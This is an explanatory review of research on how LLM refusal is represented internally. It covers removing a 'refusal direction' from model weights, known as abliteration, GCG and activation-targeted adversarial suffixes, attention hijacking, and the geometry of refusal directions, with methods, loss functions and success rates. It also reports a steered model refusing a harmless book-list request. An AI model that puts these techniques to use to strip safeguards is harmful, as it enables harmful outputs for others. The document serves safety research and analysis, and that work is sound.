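To test the effect of removing the direction, Arditi and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories, including disinformation, fraud, malware and physical harm. They checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to detect harmful content. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, and the classifier labeled most of the answers unsafe.

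The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. The team added the original difference vector at full length, at every token but only at the layer it came from. One layer is enough because the residual stream carries the added vector forward to all later layers. The models began refusing requests they would normally answer, and they gave reasons. When asked for five books about machine learning, Gemma 7B declined, saying that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful.

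There was some precedent for both inducing and suppressing refusal. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues had already amplified a harmfulness signal in Vicuna and seen more refusals. Suppressing refusal had been harder. Earlier attempts had worked on multiple-choice questions but not on free-form answers, or had made the text incoherent. The 2024 result used the same vector to do both, and it held across models that differed in size by a factor of 40.

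### Effects on other abilities

Arditi and colleagues checked whether the edit had damaged the models by comparing the edited and original versions on standard tests, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). In the largest model of each family, scores on these three tests changed by between -1.4 and +1.5 points. Llama 3 70B, for example, lost 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K. Most of the differences were within the tests' noise, although Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had some results outside it.

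TruthfulQA was the exception, with the edited models scoring consistently lower. This test asks questions to which many people believe a false answer. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The team's explanation is that the questions are close to topics that models refuse, since their categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. A model that can no longer refuse might well repeat a popular myth. The team also points out that earlier work found the same drop after removing safety training by fine-tuning, which suggests that the drop comes from losing refusal and not from this particular edit. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out that the direction also carries something else that helps a model reject false claims.

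The team also checked how well the edited models predict ordinary text, and they concede that every available measure of a chat model's coherence is flawed. The tests are also limited as evidence about a jailbreak because nearly all the questions are harmless. The direction is barely active on harmless questions, so removing it should change little there. Good arithmetic after the edit does not show that the model's answers to harmful requests are accurate or useful. A judge like StrongREJECT's assesses this more directly.

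### How one suffix suppressed the direction

The team also used the direction to examine a GCG attack. They found one adversarial suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models, and collected 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding any string.

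The researchers measured how closely the activation at the last token before the answer pointed along the refusal direction. The alignment was strong for harmful instructions, both alone and with a random suffix. Adding the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level for harmless instructions.

To see how this happened, Arditi and colleagues asked which components normally produce the signal. Because the residual stream is a sum, the inner product of a component's output with $r$ gives that component's direct contribution. They picked the eight attention heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. Those heads normally attend to the tokens of the instruction, where the harmful content is. When the adversarial suffix was present, their attention shifted from the instruction to the suffix, and their contributions to the refusal direction dropped.

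In this account, the suffix greatly reduces how much information about the harmful words reaches the position where the answer begins. The model still processes the words themselves exactly as before, because in this kind of transformer a later token cannot alter the activations of an earlier one.

The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence for the direction itself. It comes from one suffix and one small model, and the team observed the shift in attention without intervening on it, for instance by forcing the eight heads to attend to the instruction again to see whether refusal returned. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, later ran such interventions on Gemma 2 2B, drawing on 1,200 suffixes. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens before the answer, successful attacks almost always failed.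 When they copied the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks worked. These results support the account for many suffixes beyond the original, at least in GCG-style attacks.

### Is the direction necessary and sufficient?

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In logic these words allow no exceptions, but the experiments support a more limited claim.

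The removal test shows that these models' refusals of these requests usually depended on something along $r$, though a few refusals survived the removal. The test requests were all openly harmful, but chat models also decline requests for other reasons, such as because they lack an ability or the request is unclear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and reports a distinct direction for each. It also reports that some components of refusal remain after ablation.

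On HarmBench, the edited Llama 2 models complied with harmful requests much less often when given their developer's standard safety instructions. Presumably the edit disabled the refusal learned in training but left the models able to follow a written instruction to refuse. The instructions made little difference for Qwen models.

In the addition test, the size of the push is a strength. Write $\mu$ for the average harmful activation and $\nu$ for the average harmless one, so that the unscaled vector is $\mu - \nu$. Adding it to an average harmless activation gives

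$$\nu + (\mu - \nu) = \mu,$$

so at that layer and position the model is in roughly the state that a harmful request would have produced. The push is therefore not an extreme one that no real prompt could cause (though applying it at every token is less natural). For the same reason, however, it transfers everything that differs on average between the two groups of requests, and the test cannot separate the part that triggers refusal from the parts that come along with it.

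In the invented model with slots A and B, only B affects refusal. The difference in means is $(1, 1)$. Removing that direction from a harmful activation $(1, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0)$, and the model stops refusing. Adding $(1, 1)$ to a harmless activation $(0, 0)$ makes the model refuse. The direction passes both tests, even though its A component has no effect on refusal. The direction $(0, 1)$, B alone, also passes both. Passing both tests therefore doesn't show that a direction is the only one that works or that every part of it matters.

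Despite its title, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* presents its result as proof that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one. It describes its method as relying on several rules of thumb and probably not the best available. The search considered only differences between two averages and kept one direction per model, so it could not show how many others would also work. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work that found families of directions able to mediate refusal.

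It is also unclear what the direction represents. The team chose its name for convenience and says that the vector might instead represent harm or danger, or might not match any concept people have a word for. The team's data could hardly separate harm from refusal, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and almost none of the harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* sorts its prompts by whether the model refused them, which comes closer to isolating refusal, although models still tend to refuse the more harmful requests.

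Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction from a chat model also distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones in the corresponding base model. A base model has not yet learned to refuse as an assistant, so the direction probably begins as a representation of something like harm, which later training connects to refusal. This agrees with the evidence that safety training adjusts parts formed in pretraining more than it adds new ones. But they only read the base model's activations, which doesn't establish what the direction does there. *Minionese* reports that researchers have since used interventions to separate a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction.

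The finding covers 13 models, all openly available. Arditi and colleagues warn that it may not extend to larger models, the leading commercial models, or models trained by future methods.

### The argument for publishing

The team argued that publishing their method for removing refusal from any of these models barely changed the risk from open weights. Others had already shown that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes safety training, so anyone with the weights and some determination could produce a jailbroken model. The developers had also released a base version of every model in the study, without any safety training. The new method was simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning, and the team accepted that it made jailbreaking easier, but only marginally.

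The team weighed the risks of publishing against the value of the warning. Models were becoming more capable, and a developer deciding whether to release the weights of a more dangerous one ought to know how little its trained refusals would restrain someone who has them. The team hoped the result would inform such decisions and encourage more robust safety training.

Part of this reasoning was wrong, because demand for a jailbreak easier than fine-tuning was higher than the project's supervisor had expected. The supervisor had assumed that anyone who really wanted a jailbroken model would fine-tune one, and later acknowledged the mistake. Hobbyists adopted a variant of the weight edit under the name "abliteration", helped by software and tutorials that other people wrote. The model-sharing site Hugging Face came to host about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, three of which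 passed 100,000 downloads.

The supervisor still thinks jailbroken open models would have been available either way. That is likely, because fine-tuning was already well known and one person who fine-tunes a model can share it with everyone else. But the original argument compared what a determined person could do before and after publication. The number of people who use a jailbroken model also depends on how easy it is to make one, and publication affected that more than the team had expected.

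## 2025: prompts built to change the model's internal state

To remove the refusal direction, an attacker has to control the running model or its weights. In 2025 several groups looked for prompts with the same internal effect. They identified internal states associated with compliance, then searched for a suffix that puts the unmodified model into one of them. Finding the suffix still requires white-box access to some model, but using it does not.

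A prompt may not be able to reproduce the effect of a direct edit, which can set an activation to any vector, because it can produce only the states that some sequence of tokens leads to. A suffix is limited further because it comes after the request. It can't change the activations at the harmful words, only those from its own position onwards, including at the template tokens just before the answer.

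### An internal target in place of a target sentence

GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, but a model can open agreeably and then refuse. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, show a case in which Gemma 2 2B announced the tutorial it was asked for and declined to write it in the next line. Their method, Subspace Rerouting, drops the target sentence. It marks out a region of activation space in which the model does not refuse, and searches for a suffix $s$ that moves the activations there. The loss is

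$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k\big(h_k(s), E_k\big),$$

where $h_k(s)$ is the activation at layer $k$ when the model reads the request with the suffix, $E_k$ is the chosen region at that layer, $d_k$ measures the distance to it, and $\alpha_k$ sets how much the layer counts. The search procedure is adapted from GCG. Since the loss depends on nothing beyond the last chosen layer, each trial run can stop there, which saves much of the computation.

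The most successful version defines the region with probes. Winninger and colleagues took 60 harmful requests, gave each a harmless twin by changing a few words, and trained a probe at each layer to tell them apart. In Llama 3.2 1B the probes were over 95% accurate from the third layer on. If $p_k$ is the probability of "harmful" according to the probe at layer $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_k \alpha_k \log(1 - p_k),$$

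which falls as the probes' outputs move towards "harmless".

Although a probe is poor evidence of a cause, the signal it reads can still be a useful target for a prompt search. In the invented model with slots A and B, editing A directly does not affect refusal. But one early layer writes both slots, so a suffix that brings A to 0 by causing an error in that layer also brings B to 0. This is not guaranteed to work, because the search may find a suffix that changes A in some other way.

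Another version aims at the refusal direction $r$. If the original request produces an activation $h^{*}$, a direct edit would change its component along $r$ from $r \cdot h^{*}$ to $(1+a)\,r \cdot h^{*}$, where $a=-1$ removes the component and $a=-2$ reverses it. The suffix search tries to reach the same number by minimising, at each chosen layer,

$$\big(r \cdot h(s) - (1+a)\, r \cdot h^{*}\big)^2.$$

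If the component is 7, for example, the target is 0 for removal and −7 for reversal. Winninger and colleagues added a term that discourages changes at right angles to $r$, but it made little difference.

The probe and the direction both put the boundary near $r \cdot h = 0$, because the probes' weights pointed roughly along $r$ and their thresholds were close to zero. The probe version still worked far more often on three of the four models. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss for the direction. One difference is that the probe loss keeps falling however far an activation moves past the boundary, while the direction's squared loss penalises overshooting the chosen value as much as falling short.

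They also ran the direction search in reverse, looking for words that would increase the component along $r$ when added to an unfinished question about how to create something. The search returned slurs, insults and words for malicious things. The refusal direction in this small model apparently responds to offensive vocabulary as well as dangerous requests, which fits the suspicion that it represents something broader than refusal.

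The last version targets attention. Arditi and colleagues found that, with the suffix they examined, heads that normally attend to the harmful words attended to the suffix instead. Winninger and colleagues saw the same shift when they compared successful and failed attacks. They turned this shift into an objective by choosing a few heads that seemed important for refusal and rewarding attention from those heads to the suffix. A variant that shrinks the heads' output did slightly better. Both were much weaker than the probe version except on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where almost any randomly chosen head in the late layers worked as well. Success on that model is therefore not evidence that the chosen heads matter.

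All three versions share a weakness, because a suffix can move the model out of the refusal region without eliciting a harmful answer. In one run, the suffix with the lowest loss failed, while many with higher losses worked. Long suffixes often changed the subject, and Llama answered nearly all the requests about bombs with recipes for cakes that had an "explosion" of flavour. Other answers used the weapon as the name of a Python class. Winninger and colleagues attribute this to their training examples, since 46% of AdvBench concerns cybersecurity and a direction computed from it partly encodes programming.

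### Why a shift at one layer was not enough

Winninger and colleagues then varied how many layers the probe version targeted in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. When they targeted a single middle layer, every attack failed. The suffix made the probe at that layer classify the request as harmless, but within a few layers the probes classified it as harmful again, and the model refused. Adding a late layer as a second target raised the success rate to 54%, and adding a third target between those two raised it to 100%.

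The result suggests that later layers can detect a harmful request again instead of only passing along what earlier layers detected. The harmful words remain in the prompt with their activations unchanged, so later attention heads can again copy information from them to the position where the answer begins. Winninger and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the representation changes across layers. Refusal directions computed at separate layers become nearly parallel about two thirds of the way through the model, and a shift made before that point may not carry over into the representation that later layers use.

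The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the number of targeted layers and their depth changed together. Targeting only a late layer would have helped separate them. It is also possible that the middle probe detects something with no role in refusal, as a probe on slot A would. Winninger and colleagues say they compared too few combinations to draw a conclusion about strategy.

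In their other internal experiment, they ran the same model on harmful requests in four ways: unchanged, with random tokens added, with a suffix from the direction search, and with a direct edit at the layers the search had targeted. With the edit, the activations moved back towards refusal between edited layers. With the suffix, they stayed on the non-refusing side throughout, even at layers the search had not targeted. Measured by KL divergence from the unchanged run, the suffix also changed the activations less than the edit did, especially in the later layers. Its effect was about as large as that of random tokens.

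A plausible explanation is that later layers compute refusal from several parts of the activation. The edit changes the component along $r$ but leaves other traces of a harmful request, which those layers could use to rebuild the signal. A suffix acts through the model's ordinary computation, so it is more likely to change that component and the other traces together.

However, the comparison used only successful suffixes, and the search aimed for a stronger reversal than the edit applied, which favours the suffixes in comparisons of how long the shift lasts. "Close to normal" also means close to a run in which the model refuses. The low divergence shows that the suffix disturbs little overall, but it does not show that the model is in the state a harmless request would produce.

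Winninger and colleagues suspected that no prompt could produce the edited activations at all. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a form of this for steering, the addition of a fixed vector to the activations. A model with a limited context window can read only a finite number of prompts, so prompts reach only a finite number of points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation off its point, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero:

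$$P(\tilde h_i = h'_k) = 0,$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is the steered activation at token $i$ of one prompt and $h'_k$ is the ordinary activation at token $k$ of another. The probability is taken over the model's random starting weights, and the result carries over to trained models. It covers vectors made by difference in means. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

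In tests on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, the researchers looked for the tokens whose activations were closest to the steered ones. These tokens usually spelled out the original request, which the model then refused.

The theorem does not rule out attacks, because it concerns only exact equality. A prompt whose activations differed from the steered ones only in the tenth decimal place would still not count as a match, and Mishra and colleagues leave to later work the question of how close a prompt can get. Subspace Rerouting does not need a match. Its suffix only has to move the activation $h$ into the region where $r \cdot h < 0$, which is half of the entire space.

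Prompts can also stop a model from refusing without moving its activations toward those produced by steering. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of compliance before a request, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

They warn against treating an edit that removes refusal as proof that a prompt can remove it too. They tested a Llama 3 8B model that had extra training to resist internal attacks. Steering got harmful answers to 91% of requests, while forcing the answer to begin with an agreeable word got none. Other prompt attacks might still work, but the result shows that vulnerability to edits and vulnerability to prompts need to be measured separately.

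### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues took some 1,200 existing suffixes from GCG, rather than designing new ones around a mechanism, and asked why a few worked on many requests and most on only some. They use "universality" to mean how wide a range of unseen harmful requests a suffix works on.

The blocking and patching experiments described earlier showed that a GCG suffix works mainly by passing information to the template tokens that precede the answer. Much of its effect is therefore complete before the model begins its answer. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

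They then measured how thoroughly a suffix takes over. At any position $i$, the attention step adds up contributions from the tokens that the position can read:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} c_{j \to i}.$$

Each contribution $c_{j \to i}$ combines the heads' attention to token $j$ with the information they copy from it. The dominance score measures how much of the sum of these contributions comes from the suffix. Attention weights alone would be a poorer measure because a head can attend strongly to a token but copy almost nothing from it.

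By this score, GCG suffixes dominate the template tokens to an abnormal degree, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.55, though this leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The relationship would make sense if the suffix outweighs the request, since its effect should then depend little on what the request says. Two further results are better evidence of causation. Rewarding hijacking during the search produced more universal suffixes, and suppressing it in the running model made attacks fail more often.

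*SALSA* (2026) builds on this account. If some suffixes are more universal than others, a search algorithm's output is a distribution that an attacker can learn and sample from, rather than a single string.

The arithmetic of attention explains why added tokens can have this effect. The weights that a head assigns from one position must sum to 1, so whatever the suffix gains, other tokens lose. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, put this as a formula. Let $z_t$ be the head's raw score for token $t$, let $Z = \sum_t e^{z_t}$ over the original tokens, and let $Z_s$ be the same sum over the added ones. If the original scores stay the same, the weight $A_j$ of each original token becomes

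$$A'_j = A_j \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + Z_s}.$$

When $Z_s$ is three times $Z$, everything else in the prompt has to share a quarter of the head's attention.

Srivastava and Panda applied this to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. In their tests, these instructions told the model to refuse harmful requests. They ranked heads by how much attention they paid to the instructions while the model was answering. Deleting up to 20 of the top heads overturned at most one refusal in any of three models. They also optimised five tokens to draw attention away from the instructions in the layers where such heads are common. Adding these tokens to the prompt overturned refusals on 36% of prompts in Mistral 7B, 30% in Llama 3 8B and only 1% in Gemma 2 9B, although Gemma's attention to the instructions in the targeted layers fell by 46% on average.

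They conclude that safety depends on where these heads direct attention, and that the heads are not removable parts. This could be right, because a deleted head contributes nothing, while a redirected one contributes misleading information. Winninger and colleagues also found that switching off single heads did not jailbreak their models.

The comparison is uneven, however. Srivastava and Panda selected heads by what they attend to, not by their effect on refusal, so the deletions may have failed only because they picked the wrong heads. The added tokens, by contrast, can affect everything downstream. Srivastava and Panda also scored answers by keyword matching, which is unreliable.

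A more direct test is to restore the model's attention to its safety instructions and see whether it refuses again. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports this test on Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. The attack alters an image so that the model pays less attention to its safety instructions. Raising the attention scores of those instructions, while leaving the altered image unchanged, cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 26%. The loss of attention therefore seems important to this attack, though raising attention to safety instructions might increase refusals under any attack.

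The explanations based on hijacking and on the refusal direction appear to describe one process, in which a suffix acts through attention and weakens the refusal signal as a result. Certain tokens, such as punctuation and template markers, are attention sinks, meaning they draw far more attention than their content warrants. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes often become sinks too. Strengthening their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. Their effect accumulates from layer to layer and suppresses the residual stream's alignment with the refusal direction.

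### Suppressing refusal as a search objective

An attack search can penalise refusal in the model's output or in its internal activations. The attack in *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2024) penalises refusals in the output, alongside the usual search for an affirmative answer. The attack in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) penalises activations along the refusal direction.

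An odd result led them to it. Researchers had assumed that a suffix optimised for one request would work mainly on that request, and that a universal suffix required optimising over many requests at once. Huang and colleagues made one GCG suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all 50. Even a randomly chosen suffix had a higher success rate across all the requests, on average, than suffixes had on their own requests.

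If the search found the best possible suffix for each request, no borrowed suffix could beat it, so GCG's results must be far from optimal. Luck accounts for some of the spread, since restarting the search from other random seeds changed a suffix's universality considerably. The choice of request also mattered. But Huang and colleagues suspected that the few suffixes that generalised well, fewer than 10% of the total, did so by switching off refusal in general instead of forcing a particular opening. Their objective makes that an explicit aim:

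$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid q, s) + \beta \sum_{h} (r \cdot h)^2.$$

Here $q$ is the request, $y$ is a target answer, $h$ runs over the residual-stream activations at the last input token in every layer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

This objective uses the refusal direction $r$ twice. First, a penalty pushes the component along $r$ towards zero. Because the penalty is squared, it discourages a reversed component as much as a positive one, so the search is for text that has the same effect as ablation. Subspace Rerouting, by contrast, can push the component past zero. Second, the target $y$ is the answer that the same model gave after Huang and colleagues removed the direction from its activations, rather than a stock opening. The model is therefore known to be able to write the target, and the target ties the suffix to the request, which a purely internal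 loss does not.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty. On Llama 3 8B, plain GCG succeeded on 2% of requests. Adding the penalty raised that to 50% with a stock opening and 58% with the model's own answer. Huang and colleagues also tried finding the target with a sparse autoencoder instead of the refusal direction, but those attacks were consistently weaker.

Suffixes found on Llama 3 also worked on commercial models of the time, without being optimised against them. The best one succeeded on 76% of new requests to GPT-4o, but much of that success came from the handwritten jailbreak that its search started from, which reached 56% without the penalty. When the search started from GCG, the penalty raised the rate from 2% to 22%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the automated judge often missed harmful answers in foreign languages or in code, which these suffixes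 sometimes produced.

Subspace Rerouting's suffixes, by contrast, hardly transferred, with rates at or near zero for most combinations of its four small models. Winninger and colleagues attribute this to the attack's precision, since a suffix fitted closely to one model's activations need not fit another's. Huang and colleagues kept an output target and penalised the refusal direction at every layer, which may favour cruder suffixes that work on more models, but nobody has compared the methods on the same models. Both methods can target the refusal direction, so targeting it is evidently not enough to make a suffix transfer.

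*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the possible reasons a suffix transfers into three measurable quantities: how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the activation against that direction, and how far it moves the activation perpendicular to it. Huang and colleagues' penalty acts only on the component along $r$, so if a suffix transferred because of perpendicular movement, their objective would neither measure nor control the cause.

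## 2025 and 2026: whether refusal is one mechanism or several

The 2024 work did not establish how many other directions can switch refusal on and off, or whether the direction that Arditi and colleagues found represents harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. The answers affect how much an attacker gains by removing one direction and how much a defender can learn by monitoring one.

### Cones of directions that control refusal

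Instead of computing a refusal direction from averages, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for one. They started from a random vector $r$ and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablate}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablate}}$ is low when removing $r$ makes the model answer harmful requests, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}}$ is low when adding $r$ makes it refuse harmless ones. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalises $r$ if removing it changes the model's answers to harmless requests.

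In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing these directions ended refusal about as well as removing the difference-in-means direction, with fewer side effects. Qwen2.5 14B scored 70.8 on TruthfulQA before any intervention, 63.3 without the difference-in-means direction and 67.9 without the new one. Averaged over seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller with the new directions. Some of the drop, which Arditi and colleagues had attributed to the loss of refusal itself, probably came from other information in their vector, since removing the new direction ends refusal about as well but lowers the score less.

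Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They describe a region as a cone,

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, because a reversed direction would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it. The search trained the edges of the cone together with random mixtures of them, and the team tested 256 sampled directions from each cone.

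Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The least effective directions in a cone got worse as its dimensions increased, though more slowly in the larger Qwen models. Different directions also worked on different requests. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions from a cone and keeping the best result for each request worked better than generating the same number of answers with a single direction, but this advantage disappeared with many tries.

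A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model has three slots and refuses whenever their sum is positive. A harmless request produces $(0, 0, 0)$ and a harmful one $(1, 1, -1)$. Removing the first slot leaves $(0, 1, -1)$, whose sum is 0, so the model answers. Removing the second slot has the same effect. Removing any mixture $(a, b, 0)$ of length 1, with $a$ and $b$ not negative, lowers the sum by

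$$(a+b)^2 = 1 + 2ab,$$

which is at least 1, so the model answers again. Adding any of these directions to the harmless request makes the model refuse. A whole two-dimensional cone therefore passes both tests, even though this model makes every decision by checking one sum.

### Independence under intervention

It is tempting to treat perpendicular directions as independent. If $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular and $v$ has length 1, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

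$$r \cdot (x - v(v \cdot x)) = r \cdot x.$$

This holds only at the layer where the removal takes place. Later layers compute from the altered activation and may write less along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the difference-in-means direction or another refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are independent over a set of layers if, at each layer $\ell$ in the set,

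$$\cos(x^{(\ell)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(\ell)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ when $\mu$ is removed at every layer up to that point, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Removing one direction must leave the other as strongly represented as before at every layer. A trained network is unlikely to satisfy this exactly, so the search penalised deviations, measured at the last token of harmful requests.

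The search found several such directions in each model. Removing any one of them jailbroke the model more often than removing a random vector, but each new direction was less effective than the ones before. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is the study's best evidence that refusal has more than one component. Prompts can also act on these components. When the team modified GCG to suppress one of the independent directions, the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did.

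However, the criterion concerns only what the model represents. Two signals could have no effect on each other and still feed into the same decision. The searches also all used the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues had generated by removing the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

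*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy. The others cover requests that need an ability the model lacks, requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete or unanswerable questions, and harmless requests that look dangerous. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

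Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions had the same effect on how often the model refused. The test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person raised refusals to 100% of harmful and 97% of harmless requests, and the one for hate speech raised both to 100%. The content of the refusals varied by direction. One direction made the model remark that it was not human, another made it briefly express confusion, and others made it warn about safety or the law.

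Any two directions will look alike when refusal rates are near 100%, so the similar results at weaker strengths are more informative. There were also exceptions, such as in Qwen, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates at 50% and 47%, almost where they started.

Removing directions separated the categories more clearly. According to the study, removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories overturned 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, compared with only 2% to 14% for the safety direction. The safety direction's low rate is hard to reconcile with its reported effect on safety refusals, unless few of the test requests concerned safety.

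A small calculation shows how directions can have similar effects when added but different effects when removed. Suppose the direction for category $c$ is $s + t_c$, where $s$ is common to all categories and $t_c$ is specific to that category. If all these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the directions for any two categories have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. Adding any of the directions adds the same $s$, so the model refuses in each case, though $t_c$ may affect the wording.

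Now let a request from category $c$ produce the activation $s + t_c$, and remove the direction of another category $k$. What remains is

$$(s + t_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}(s + t_k) = \tfrac{1}{2}s + t_c - \tfrac{1}{2}t_k.$$

Half of the common signal remains, which may be enough to cause a refusal. The average of all 11 directions is $s + \bar t$, where $\bar t$ is the average of the category-specific parts. Subtracting that average leaves $t_c - \bar t$, which has no component along $s$.

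The study's sparse autoencoders support this view, showing a small core of features that are active across many kinds of refusal and a larger number that are active in only one or a few. The view is also compatible with cones, since several signals can contribute to the same decision. Arditi and colleagues could find one direction that worked well because all their harmful requests belonged to the same broad category.

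### Separate signals for harm and refusal

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (not the CASPER team) used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025). They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that follow the request. They had noticed that models refuse far less often without those template tokens, which suggests that the refusal forms there.

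At the end of the request, the model's activations for harmful requests it accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later position whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the earlier position and the refusal direction from the later one had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

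Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the two cannot be distinguished by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues instead appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer with a word of agreement or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to agreement, while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

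The test shows that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact, because "No" is a typical word of refusal. On harmful requests, adding the refusal direction also changed the correct reply to "No". A direction that only makes such words more likely would produce both results, whatever the model's judgement of harm.

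Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between types of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The consistency of refusal directions seems to contradict the study of 11 categories, but that study includes many refusals unrelated to risk, and its safety directions were also relatively close together.

*Minionese* applies the distinction to translated requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, and with over 70% in languages with much less training data. For Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the activations often had too small a component along the refusal direction. Respelling languages such as Korean or Arabic in Latin letters appeared to weaken the representation of harm itself. The claim that refusal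 fails only at the later step remains a hypothesis, because the evidence that the model represents harm comes from probes.

### Whether successful jailbreaks hide the harm

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) reports that effective jailbreaks reduce the model's perception of harm. This appears to conflict with *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026), which reports that harmful features remain active.

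Ball and colleagues studied 25 types of jailbreak. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between the model's activations on the same request with and without the jailbreak. Subtracting one type's vector also stopped most attacks of other types. On average, at most 14% of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of equal length. Random changes therefore break many jailbreaks, but the larger effect of the jailbreak vectors suggests that different attacks share a component.

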